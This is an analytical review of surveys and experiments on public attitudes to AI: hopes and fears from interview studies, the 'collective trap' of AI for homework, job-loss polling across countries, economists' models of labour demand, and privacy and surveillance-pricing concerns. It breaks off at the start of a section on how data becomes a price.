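Four recent studies let people talk more freely. The largest is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, which then sorted the answers into categories. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded people speaking into a microphone. YouGov had an AI interviewer put up to 12 questions to members of its opt-in panel. For the smallest study, *What Does Main Street Really Think About AI?* (2026), the Independent Center, a group that focuses on independent voters, talked to 15 of them by video.

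| Study | Participants | Opening question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | What would AI do for you if you could wave a magic wand? |
| Slingshot Strategies | 1,087 US adults | How do you feel about AI? |
| YouGov | 1,184 interviews with US adults | What would you say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies? |
| Independent Center | 15 US independents aged 19 to 42 | Has AI become more real to you in the past year? |

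Only Slingshot's sample resembles an ordinary national poll. Most of Anthropic's interviewees lived outside North America, and YouGov warns that its participants, who chose to chat with an AI, don't represent the country.

Most of the hopes were practical. Anthropic's interviewees most often wanted AI to take over routine tasks so that they could do better work (19%). Many who first talked about productivity said, when asked what it was for, that they wanted more time with their families. In YouGov's interviews, 63% brought up everyday uses, mostly with approval. Health was the only other theme, out of 13, with a positive tone. The independents hoped for help with shopping lists, reminders and running small businesses.

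People raised false or unreliable information at least as readily as jobs. In Anthropic's interviews, 27% complained that AI is unreliable and 22% worried about jobs and the economy. Accuracy and bias were YouGov's second most common theme, ahead of work, which 29% discussed. Slingshot's respondents volunteered concerns about job loss, misinformation and a lack of regulation. Asked what they wanted from policymakers, the Independent Center's participants most often requested a label on anything AI had generated.

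Some of the published figures depend more than others on how the question was asked. Slingshot reports that 48% of respondents reacted with fear or firm opposition to AI replacing jobs, but it had just told them that an AI executive thought AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. YouGov asked people to imagine addressing the heads of AI companies, which may be why 32% talked about corporate responsibility and trust.

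It is harder to establish whether the same people hold both the hopes and the fears. At least 88% of Anthropic's interviewees named a hope and a concern, but the interviewer had asked for both. So Anthropic checked whether people who raised a particular benefit were more likely to raise the matching harm, and found that they were for all five pairs it examined. The link was strongest for emotional support, where 16% raised the benefit, 12% raised the danger of dependence and 22% raised at least one, so about 6% raised both (16 + 12 − 22). If the two were unrelated, about 2% would have raised both.

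The link between hope and fear was weakest for money. Of the interviewees, 28% spoke of AI improving their economic position and 18% spoke of it taking away people's work or income. The overlap was about 1.6 times what chance would produce, or 8% of interviewees (0.28 × 0.18 × 1.6). Most people who raised one of these subjects did not raise the other. This may be because the gains went to particular kinds of worker. A real economic benefit was described by 47% of entrepreneurs and other independent workers, but only 14% of employees of institutions. Anthropic's conclusion that hope and fear coexist within each person fits what people said about companionship better than what they said about jobs.

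The other studies offer examples more than counts. Slingshot Strategies classed a third of its respondents as "concerned but mixed", the largest group. One of them, a man from Ohio, called AI "scary and intriguing at the same time" and was using it more and more at work. In YouGov's study, the 63% who discussed everyday uses and the 32% who discussed corporate responsibility could be different people, so the percentages don't show whether the same people use AI and fear it. The Independent Center asked each of its 15 participants for both a hope and a worry. They hoped for small things and worried about far larger ones, including AI slipping out of human control. Two of them wanted AI sharply curtailed or shut down.

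### The reasons people give

People rarely explained directly why they use AI despite fearing it, but a few reasons recur in what they said. The most common is probably that they already see the benefits and expect the harms later. Anthropic recorded whether interviewees had seen each benefit or harm first-hand, in their own lives or other people's, or only expected it. The table gives percentages of all interviewees.

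| Benefit | Raised it | Had seen it | Matching harm | Raised it | Had seen it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | 33 | 30 | Losing the ability to think | 17 | 8 |
| Better decisions | 22 | 19 | Unreliable answers | 37 | 29 |
| Emotional support | 16 | 13 | Emotional dependence | 12 | 5 |
| Saving time | 50 | 37 | Losing time or getting busier | 18 | 17 |
| Economic gain | 28 | 19 | Losing work or income | 18 | 4 |

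About two-thirds of people who mentioned economic gains had seen them, but fewer than a quarter of those who mentioned economic losses had. People also expected dependence and the loss of mental skills more often than they had seen them. By contrast, most who complained of wrong answers and wasted time had already experienced them, and so had nearly everyone who said AI made them busier. A skill takes years to fade, so people notice its loss much later than a chatbot's mistake, which shows up the same day. The sample somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because most people whom Claude had harmed more than helped would have stopped using it.

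Whether it makes sense for people who fear AI to keep using it depends on what they fear. An Israeli lawyer told Anthropic's interviewer that AI saved time on contracts, but wondered whether using it meant losing the ability to read unaided. A lawyer with that worry could protect the skill by using AI less. Someone who expects AI to eliminate her job can use a chatbot every day without contradicting herself, because giving it up wouldn't stop her employer from replacing her.

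Other people describe benefiting from AI in ways that involve a loss for someone else. Hillary, a 32-year-old in the Independent Center's group, runs several businesses in Tennessee and uses AI for work she "used to have to pay personnel for", which she counted as a reason for hope. The people she no longer pays might answer differently. If Pew had called them and her, their replies could have produced a gap between how people rate AI's effects on themselves and on society, without anyone being mistaken.

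Some people who find AI useful themselves worry about its effect on children. Among the teachers Anthropic interviewed, 24% had seen signs of people losing the ability to think for themselves, presumably in their pupils. Among tradespeople, only 4% had seen such signs, while 45% had learned something through AI. An adult who teaches herself a subject with a chatbot may believe it is good for her but bad for a 14-year-old who has to write an essay. Still, people often rate their own prospects above other people's on matters unrelated to AI, and that habit may explain some of the difference between how they think AI will affect them and how they think it will affect society.

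Another reason is that people like AI but distrust its owners. One woman over 55 told YouGov's interviewer that she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine, but did not want "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman" deciding how her government should act or how she should live. (Musk owns the AI company xAI, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.) A 75-year-old in Slingshot's study thought many of the companies meant well, but expected them to cut corners on safety when profit required it.

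In the Independent Center's group, almost everyone thought that insiders make the decisions about AI for their own benefit. The question, whether politicians, regulators and technology executives had "Main Street" in mind, was somewhat leading, but the answers are useful because enthusiasts gave them too. Hillary expected people in power to manipulate algorithms for their own ends. Kyle, a healthcare practitioner who used AI as an assistant and even as a therapist, thought insiders were shaping a technology that ordinary people were still trying to understand. The distrust extends beyond small groups. In Anthropic's national survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

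Businesses that pay for AI have a similar worry. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's post on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, reports that 86% of business owners and executives agreed that full control over the AI they use should be a priority, and 56% feared that competitors would benefit from models trained on their company's data. Better rules or different owners of AI might satisfy these customers, but would do less for a translator whose clients can now get the work done for free.

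Finally, some people use AI to keep up. A French freelance software engineer told Anthropic's interviewer that their balance of work and rest had not changed at all, because they now had to run faster "to stay in place". The pressure is explicit for the 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey whose jobs require AI. People under this pressure may find AI helpful and still wish that nobody had it.

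### The collective trap

Economists have a model of that wish. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, define a product market trap as a product that people feel pressured to use because others do, even though they would prefer it did not exist. Suppose that using the product while others use it is worth U to someone, that going without it while others use it is worth N, and that a world in which nobody has it is worth Z. She will use the product, if it is free, whenever U is greater than N. She is trapped when

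Z > U > N

For a dishwasher, N and Z are about equal, because a person without one is no worse off when the neighbours buy one. A product can be a trap only if N falls as more people use it. For example, a student who quits Instagram on her own may miss invitations, but if everyone quit, she would get them some other way.

The researchers measured these values for TikTok, Instagram and, for comparison, map apps among more than 1,000 US college students. They asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks, or how much they would pay to have the app switched off across their university. To discourage careless answers, they told students that they would later draw some offers at random and carry out any that the student's answers implied she would accept. The table shows the average value that users placed on four weeks' access. Positive figures are what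 users would need to be paid to give up access, and negative figures are what they would pay to be rid of it.

| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user alone | $55 | $47 |
| The user, with other participants also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the user | −$24 | −$6 |

On the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 a month to its users. But they would have paid $24 for themselves and their fellow students all to be without it. In the terms above, U − N is $55 and U − Z is −$24, so Z − N is $79, which is the average cost to a TikTok user of being left out while everyone else stays on. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53. Non-users disliked the platforms even more, and 83% of those without TikTok would have paid something to have it switched off across campus.

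The number of users who were trapped is less certain. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform on campus. But when the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without it, only 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. People who wished a platform gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out (76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok). Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, so the method doesn't classify every popular product as a trap.

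A university is also only part of a student's social world. The switch-off depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues explained in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of it happening at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued Instagram's existence even less, which suggests that the study understated the trap because participants doubted the switch-off would happen.

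### Parents, homework and AI

Unlike social media, chatbots are useful even to people whose friends don't use them. But other people's use can still hurt non-users if it raises the standard they are judged against. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in the context of school, with parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18.

In the main experiment, 993 American parents stated the most money they would give up for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. They answered for four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 received the subscription or a sum of money, under a rule that made it in parents' interest to answer honestly. The average offer rose by more than 60%, from roughly $17 in the 20% scenario to $28 in the 80% scenario. That is $1.83 for every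 10-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use.

Before making their offers, all the parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they are using it. A randomly chosen half also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. The warning changed parents' beliefs and raised the share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI from 44% to 57%. The amount they would pay fell by only 36 cents, well within the margin of error.

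That last result depends on the mention of benefits. In a second experiment with 999 parents, neither group read about the benefits, and the warning lowered the average offer by about $4, from $22. Parents do respond to risk, at least when nobody has just reminded them of what their child might miss. Their offers still rose with other teenagers' use.

To test whether parents infer that a popular tool must be a good one, the researchers truthfully told 674 other parents that, according to earlier responses, either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The two groups rated the product's quality almost identically and were about equally likely to want a ban. Pressure to keep up explains this pattern better than inferring quality from popularity does.

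In the experiment's main sample, 458 of the 993 parents (46%) would have preferred that no student used AI, although their own teenager did. The figure is somewhat inflated because half the sample had just read the warning. When the researchers asked these parents to explain their position, the most common reason, given by only 20%, was that a child without AI would fall behind. About 13% allowed AI only outside schoolwork, another 13% allowed only limited or supervised use, and 11% said they didn't control what their child did. Nearly a quarter offered an opinion about AI without giving a reason.

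Bursztyn and colleagues reasonably treat the 20% as a minimum, since people don't write down every motive in a sentence or two. But the other answers also matter. A parent who lets her son make pictures with AI and wants it kept out of classrooms is neither trapped nor inconsistent. More parents accepted the idea of a trade-off when it was written out for them, with 78% agreeing that AI would help their child now but that they worried about the long term. Acquiescence bias may have inflated that figure, so the motive's true importance probably lies between the two figures.

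These parents came from Prolific, and about half of those who attempted the comprehension question were excluded for failing it. More than nine in ten of those who passed already used AI. They were choosing for their children, in a setting where students are easily compared by their grades. They were not asked whether, for themselves, they would prefer that nobody used AI at work, so extending the trap from homework to jobs is an analogy.

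This explanation is plausible where people compete for things like promotions or freelance contracts, but it fits other uses badly. Another woman in YouGov's interviews had used ChatGPT to make sense of a confusing medical report. That help would have been worth just as much to her if nobody else had a chatbot, which makes uses like hers closer to using a map app than to using Instagram.

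## Fear for jobs and wages

Most Americans expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, but few workers expect to lose their own. When Pew asked in June 2026 about the next 20 years, 71% of adults said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States, up 7 points from 2024. Over the same period, the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, the share who were unsure fell from 16% to 14%, and the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5% (McClain and Park). Pessimism seems to have spread mostly among people who had expected little change or had no firm view.

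In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, job loss was already one of the main reasons Americans gave Pew for being concerned about AI.

Other pollsters have asked people about their own jobs or those of people in their household. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, described in da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, 53% overall were worried about AI taking the job of someone in their household. In a Pew Research Center survey of workers published in February 2025, 32% thought AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. Gallup asked workers about losing their current job.

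| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, June 2026 | All adults | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | All adults | They worry about AI taking the job of someone in their household | 53 |
| Pew, February 2025 | Workers | AI will mean fewer opportunities for them in the long run | 32 |
| Gallup | Workers whose employer has adopted AI | Their own job is likely to go within five years | 23 |
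| Gallup | All workers | Their own job is likely to go within five years | 18 |

The two figures are compatible, so the gap between 71% and 18% does not prove that people are too hopeful about themselves. If AI removed one job in ten over 20 years and created none, the 71% would be right about the country, and nine workers in ten would be right to expect to keep their jobs. The 18% is still a substantial share. If all those workers proved right, nearly one job in five would go within five years.

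The questions differ in more than whose job is at stake. Pew and Gallup asked what people expected, while Reuters and Ipsos asked what worried them. Some questions also covered twenty years and others five, and a longer period leaves more time for harm.

In Pew's survey of workers, 52% were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace, but only 32% expected it to lead to fewer opportunities for themselves. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have been worried about AI at work without expecting it to narrow their own prospects. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, likewise finds that only a minority worry about AI replacing them in their own jobs.

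Some people distinguish, without prompting, between worry for themselves and worry for others. Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in four countries in late 2025. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* quotes a British participant who was "not so worried for myself" but did worry about jobs in general, "especially those early in their careers".

Gallup found that 23% of workers whose employers have adopted AI thought their own job was likely to go, compared with 18% of all workers. The gap between these workers and those at other employers must be larger than 5 points, because the 18% includes both groups. If half of all workers had an employer that used AI, for example, the figure for the other half would be 13%. Seeing AI introduced at work may make the threat feel more real, or employers may have adopted it first in the kinds of work it can most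 easily replace. Still, more than three-quarters of workers whose employers had adopted AI did not think their own job was likely to go.

### Six questions in one survey

When polls give different results, there is always some doubt about whether the people or the questions differed. Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, removed most of that doubt by asking six questions about job loss in a single survey of 6,594 people, conducted through online panels on 11 March 2026. Its report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, gives the results.

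| How concerned are you about... | Concerned | Not concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government having no plan to protect workers from job losses driven by AI | 79 | 16 |
| Young people finding fewer job opportunities because of AI | 79 | 17 |
| AI eliminating entire industries faster than new ones appear | 77 | 19 |
| AI driving down wages for people like you | 72 | 22 |
| You or a family member losing a job in the next year because of AI | 56 | 38 |
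| You or a family member losing a job in the next year | 52 | 42 |

Concern about AI was 23 points lower when respondents were asked about their own family than when they were asked about young people in general. But the family question also had a one-year time limit, while the question about young people had none. The wages question helps separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of whom the question was about, because it was about "people like you" and had no time limit. At 72%, concern about wages was much closer to concern about young people than to concern about family, so the time limit probably explains a good part of the difference.

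People also have reason to fear for their wages more than for their jobs, because AI can lower pay for everyone who stays employed, while a layoff affects the person who loses the job. A translator may keep all her clients but be offered half as much per page because they now expect her to correct a machine's draft.

In the last two rows of the table, more people were concerned about losing a job to AI (56%) than about losing one for any reason (52%). This is odd, because anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job, so a person concerned about the first should be at least as concerned about the second. Blue Rose does not say whether everyone answered all six questions. If they did, at least 4% contradicted themselves. If separate halves of the sample answered the two questions, and the design effect was the same as in Annenberg's survey, chance could readily produce a difference of about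 3 points but is unlikely to explain one of 4.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it, because the specific event is easier to picture. "Losing a job" is abstract, but most people have heard about a company that replaced its staff with software. The answers may also express a feeling about AI more than an estimate of risk, since someone who dislikes AI has a reason to say "concerned" whenever a question mentions it.

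Many of the 56% of Americans who are anxious about their family's work would presumably have been anxious without AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many people AI has made anxious. In another Blue Rose survey, in December 2025, only 34% of respondents ticked "I have a secure job" in a list of statements about their finances, although retired people and others without jobs had no reason to tick it. Pollsters could check this by asking about job loss from other named causes, such as tariffs or a company takeover. If more than half of respondents were concerned about those too, the 56% would be weak evidence of a fear specific to AI.

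Survey questions that name who is to blame and who is harmed can get agreement from large majorities, and Blue Rose has a reason to want such results. It tested more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI won more support for Democrats than messages on other topics. Its report includes a script for a political video that opens by claiming AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. That is about four times the share of workers who told Gallup they thought their own job was likely to disappear in that time.

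Some of its other results fit that message less well. AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue over the previous year, but it still ranked only 29th of 39, so even a very common worry about AI may not decide many people's votes.

Reassurance from people in power does not seem to help. When Blue Rose asked 2,716 people how far they trusted government and technology industry leaders who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, 26% trusted the statement and 67% distrusted it. The question can't show whether people doubted the forecast or the people making it. 54% wanted the government to prioritize creating well-paid jobs for people who lose work to AI, 17% preferred direct payments, and 15% wanted no intervention. Majorities of both Kamala Harris voters (57%) and Donald Trump voters (51%) chose job creation.

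### Who worries most

In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to lead to job losses has risen by 12 points since 2024, more than in any other age group. The rise has mostly brought them level with other people of working age, and Pew's three age groups under 65 are now within two points of one another.

Fear about jobs may explain some of the broader change of mood among young people, though Pew's published percentages aren't enough to prove it. It is a weaker explanation for the unease of people aged 65 and over, who were the least likely to expect fewer jobs.

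People with more education also worry more. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of college graduates used AI regularly, and graduates were the most worried about losing jobs to it. Anthropic's national survey found the same pattern. Da Costa suggests that people who understand AI's abilities fear it more. That may be true of some, but daily users showed little sign of understanding AI better than other people in the Rutgers quiz. A likelier reason is that many graduates write, summarise, translate or code for a living, and chatbots can do all of these.

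Democrats have only recently become more concerned about AI than Republicans. The share of Democrats who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but their share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which left the parties about level (Pew Research Center, 2025). Roser notes that by June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Pew published that result in September as *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs*.

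The gap between Democrats and Republicans varies with the question. It was 7 points on Pew's general measure and 14 points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll on job loss, where 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried. It was 24 points when YouGov asked in September 2026 about the risks of AI as a whole, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious. Democrats may differ from Republicans more in how strongly they feel than in whether they feel uneasy.

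Democrats may have grown more suspicious of AI since 2025 partly because a Republican is president, but their concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. Education may also contribute to the gap between the parties, because graduates now lean towards the Democrats and worry more about AI and jobs. Comparing Democrats and Republicans with the same education would show how much of the gap is about party.

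### Pew's survey of 37 countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about jobs, though people in other countries are too. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a 2026 Pew survey that asked people in 37 high- and middle-income countries how AI would affect jobs in their own country over the next 20 years. The survey can't show a worldwide trend in these expectations, because Pew had previously asked the question only in the United States.

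"Fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 of the 37 countries, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In Thailand and the Philippines, more people chose "not sure". In Nigeria, nearly equal shares expected more jobs (27%) and fewer jobs (26%). The table combines TechSpot's figures with further Pew results summarized by the Russian news agency АПН in *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026).

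| Country | Percentage expecting fewer jobs |
| --- | --- |
| Australia | 76 |
| South Korea | 76 |
| United States | 71 |
| Greece | 68 |
| Canada | 61 |
| Britain | 61 |
| France | 60 |
| Median of the 37 countries | 46 |
| Nigeria | 26 |

The median is the middle country's figure when Pew ranks all 37, so it gives Nigeria and Greece equal weight despite their very different populations. The medians for the other answers were 13% (little difference), 9% (more jobs) and 25% (not sure). The full set of medians doesn't add up to 100% because a different country may be in the middle for each answer.

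Part of the gap between the United States and the median arises because people in many other countries were more likely to be unsure. Only 14% of Americans were unsure. Among Americans who chose one of the three definite answers, about 83% expected fewer jobs (71 out of 86). The same calculation with the medians gives about 68% (46 out of 68). Leaving out unsure respondents therefore narrows the gap from 25 points to about 15, though this estimate is rough because medians don't strictly combine in this way.

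People in richer countries were generally more likely to expect job losses. TechSpot attributes this to a fear that AI will mostly take white-collar jobs, which are more common in rich countries. In many of the middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people, who are the most likely to work in offices, were also more likely to expect fewer jobs, which gives this explanation some support. But much of that difference, too, arose because people with less money and schooling were more often unsure.

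Differences in awareness are another possible explanation. People who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect it to cut jobs, and a Nigerian farmer has had less reason to follow the subject than an accountant in Seoul. The two explanations are hard to separate because office workers also hear more about AI. Comparing office workers in rich and middle-income countries who had heard the same amount about AI would help separate them from other differences between countries. If these workers were equally pessimistic, the differences in national averages would come mainly from the kinds of work people do and how much they have heard.

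Income alone can't explain the differences between countries, since Greece is poorer than Canada, Britain or France but more pessimistic than all three. Something particular to English-speaking countries may also play a part. YouGov surveyed nine Western countries and found people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more likely to view AI negatively than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Even so, majorities in most of the nine expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. English-speaking countries differ more clearly from the others in their views of AI in general than in their views about jobs, where the French are about as pessimistic as the British. GZERO Media (2026) reports another international poll from 2026 that also found the most pessimism in advanced economies. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of people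 who thought AI would make society worse.

People can expect job losses without disliking AI. South Koreans were as pessimistic as anyone about jobs, but 21% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 9% of Americans.

### Gallup's more cheerful result

Five days after Pew published its findings, Gallup released a survey that seemed to contradict them. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries. More adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup works with Microsoft on the survey, which will eventually cover 140 countries. The two surveys differ enough to explain their results without assuming bias, although Microsoft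 sells AI products and so has an interest in good news.

The main difference is that Gallup asked how people feel, while Pew asked them to predict what will happen to employment. A shopkeeper can be pleased with a chatbot that answers her customers and still think the country will need fewer clerks. There is a milder version of this split in Gallup's own results. In 25 countries, a majority of people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but a majority expected it to be good for their country in only 18.

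Gallup also let people report mixed feelings by asking separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup chose this method after participants in trial interviews objected to being asked whether AI made them "more hopeful or more worried". An Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man called ChatGPT his company's 15th employee, but he also worried about jobs in his country and feared that AI might kill people. With separate questions, a country could count as positive even if a majority of its people reported worry, as long as a larger majority reported something pleasant.

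Gallup's definition of AI may have encouraged favourable answers. An abstract definition confused people in the trial interviews, so Gallup described AI by its common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and named familiar tools. This makes the question clearer, but it also draws people's attention to what a chatbot does for them, whereas Pew's question draws it to the labour market.

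Gallup and Pew also surveyed different groups of people. Gallup asked its attitude questions only of adults who had heard of AI, a median of 81%. Both surveys covered 37 countries, but not the same ones. Pew surveyed France and Germany, while Diego-Rosell said he had not yet seen results from either country, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

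Gallup found the most worry in Western countries, with the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta near the top. It called this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because AI use is common in many of these countries and daily users elsewhere tend to feel better about AI. Negative feelings also prevailed in Egypt and Palestine, so Diego-Rosell went too far in describing the worry as uniquely Western. He himself suggests that people living under stress may carry their general anxiety into their answers about AI. In Pew's survey, South Koreans are as pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs as people in any Western country.

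The United States stands out in both surveys, despite their different methods. It ranked third of 37 on expected job losses and was one of three countries where negative feelings about AI prevailed. Pew's question wording is therefore unlikely to explain American pessimism.

### Fear and the labour market

Labour statistics can test some of these fears much sooner than others. Blue Rose's question about the next year covers the period to March 2027, while Pew's forecast extends to 2046. Steady employment in 2026 would be evidence against a fear of immediate losses, but very weak evidence against a 20-year forecast.

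So far, AI does not seem to have caused large-scale job losses in the occupations most exposed to it, meaning those with many tasks that AI could perform or help with. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, found that men's employment in these occupations grew, and grew faster than women's. Workers without a bachelor's degree accounted for much of the difference.

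This is still weak evidence that AI does no harm, because these occupations might have grown faster without it. Exposure also describes what AI could do, which may differ from what employers use it for. The growth among workers without degrees is hard to reconcile with the finding that graduates worry most. Perhaps graduates worry too much, or employers are cutting graduate jobs first. Telling which would require comparing graduates in exposed occupations with graduates in other occupations.

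Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are more visible but harder to interpret. A company that hired too many people may cite AI as the reason for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors prefer hearing about efficiency to hearing a company admit to bad planning. Another company may replace staff with AI without saying so, for fear of a backlash. The announced total could therefore be too high or too low. Announcements also don't show whether replacing staff with AI works. TechSpot reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, cut 10% of its workforce, then abandoned plans for a second round after disappointing results from AI and resistance from employees. Some other employers are rehiring people they had replaced.

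Still, 99% of executives in a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, which TechSpot also cites, expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years. The public's fear is mostly about how many jobs will go, which that figure doesn't measure. An executive who expected to lose three people out of a thousand could have answered yes.

Young people's job prospects could suffer before layoffs or unemployment rose much. Employers who want fewer staff can stop replacing those who leave, which mainly affects people looking for their first job. The unemployment rate would miss some of the damage, because it counts only people who have no work and are looking for it. A graduate who hoped to be a junior analyst but works in a café counts as employed. Hiring of young workers is therefore a better early test of the fear that 79% of Blue Rose's respondents shared. But it also drops in an ordinary slowdown. To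 be good evidence that AI is the cause, a drop should be larger in occupations exposed to AI than in others, and larger for beginners than for experienced people in the same occupation.

### Why economists disagree

McClain and Park cite experts on both sides. In July 2026 *The New York Times* reported economists' warnings that AI threatens jobs. A month earlier, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had argued that there was no evidence of AI killing jobs and that it was creating them. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Slok was describing AI's effects so far while the economists were warning about the future. But economists also disagree about what happens when a technology lets people do the same work in less time.

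A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose that a report takes *a* hours to write and customers buy *Q* reports a year, so that the total work is

H = a × Q

If AI cuts the time per report by 20%, the same number of reports needs 20% fewer hours. But reports also become cheaper to produce, and customers may buy more of them. Sales would have to rise by 25% to keep total hours the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Whether they do depends on how strongly customers respond to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand, written ε. If labour is the only cost, competition passes the whole saving on to customers, and ε is constant, then total hours are proportional to

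a^(1 − ε)

When AI saves time, total hours of work fall if ε, the price elasticity of demand, is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. A 20% saving in time reduces total hours by about 11% when ε is 0.5 and increases them by 25% when ε is 2. Two economists can therefore agree about what AI can do and still disagree about jobs, because they have different views of how much more people will buy.

Total employment also depends on how customers spend the money they save. If they spend it on restaurants or nursing, jobs may grow there while report-writing jobs decline. This is the usual argument that technology changes the mix of jobs more than the number. The 71% in Pew's survey instead expect the total number to fall.

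The optimistic argument depends on there still being work for people to do. If AI writes the entire report, *a* is zero and no increase in sales will bring the hours back. The same may happen in the new jobs if AI can do those too. Past machines left many tasks that only people could do, and the pessimists' best argument is that AI may leave far fewer. That argument is also the hardest to settle with data from 2026, because employers have had little time to reorganise around the latest systems.

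AI experts are less pessimistic about jobs than the public. The comparison by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses an earlier figure for the public, 64% of whom expected fewer jobs over 20 years. Among experts, 39% expected fewer jobs, 33% little difference and 19% more. Yet experts expected AI to spread faster, assisting 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public estimated 10%. So overestimating how quickly AI will spread doesn't seem to explain the public's fear for jobs. Compared with experts, the public may expect each hour of AI use to displace more work, or may be less confident that new jobs will appear. However, AI experts are not specialists in labour markets, and many make their living from the technology.

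The model also helps explain why people can reasonably worry more about wages than about dismissal. If demand for an occupation's work falls, workers can lose their jobs or accept lower pay, and layoff counts don't include those who accept lower pay. People who lose jobs elsewhere may then compete for the remaining work, including work that AI can't do. Roofers, for example, might have to charge less if former office workers learned to fix roofs.

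## Surveillance and personalised prices

AI worries people as customers as well as workers. Many fear that companies will learn enough about them to take advantage of them. A business collects data while people shop, browse or work, and uses it to build a profile of each person, guessing what it doesn't know. It can then use the profile to watch them or decide how much to charge them. Most Americans expect AI to make their data less safe. Few seem to have heard of companies setting a different price for each person, but most object when a pollster describes it.

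### Attitudes to privacy

In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of adults expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Only 3% expected it to become more secure, while 10% expected little difference and 16% were not sure. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) describes a summer survey in which 6% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on privacy and data security and 69% expected a negative one. Privacy's net score of −63 was the lowest of the 13 areas in the survey, followed by −50 for children's safety online and −46 for jobs.

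Heavy users were just as negative, perhaps because people who use a chatbot every day can learn how often it gets facts wrong but can't see who has copied their data.

These questions don't distinguish between hackers stealing passwords, shops tracking customers and police obtaining customers' records. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) comes closer to addressing the last of these. It asked 1,003 US citizens whether technology companies had a greater obligation to protect customers' privacy or to cooperate with the government against terrorism and crime. Respondents chose privacy over cooperation by 62% to 20%, even though the wording gave the government a good reason for wanting the data. The question didn't mention AI, so it measures a more general attitude.

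Employers can also use personal data to set pay. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to charge some customers more and pay some workers less, as Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. The companies include Uber, Walmart and Target. The American Economic Liberties Project's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 78% of likely Colorado voters supported a ban on using surveillance data to set consumer prices or workers' pay, and 20% opposed it. One question covered both uses, so the result can't show whether people mind more about prices or pay. Nearly three-quarters of those polled had heard little or nothing about the practice.

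### How data becomes a price

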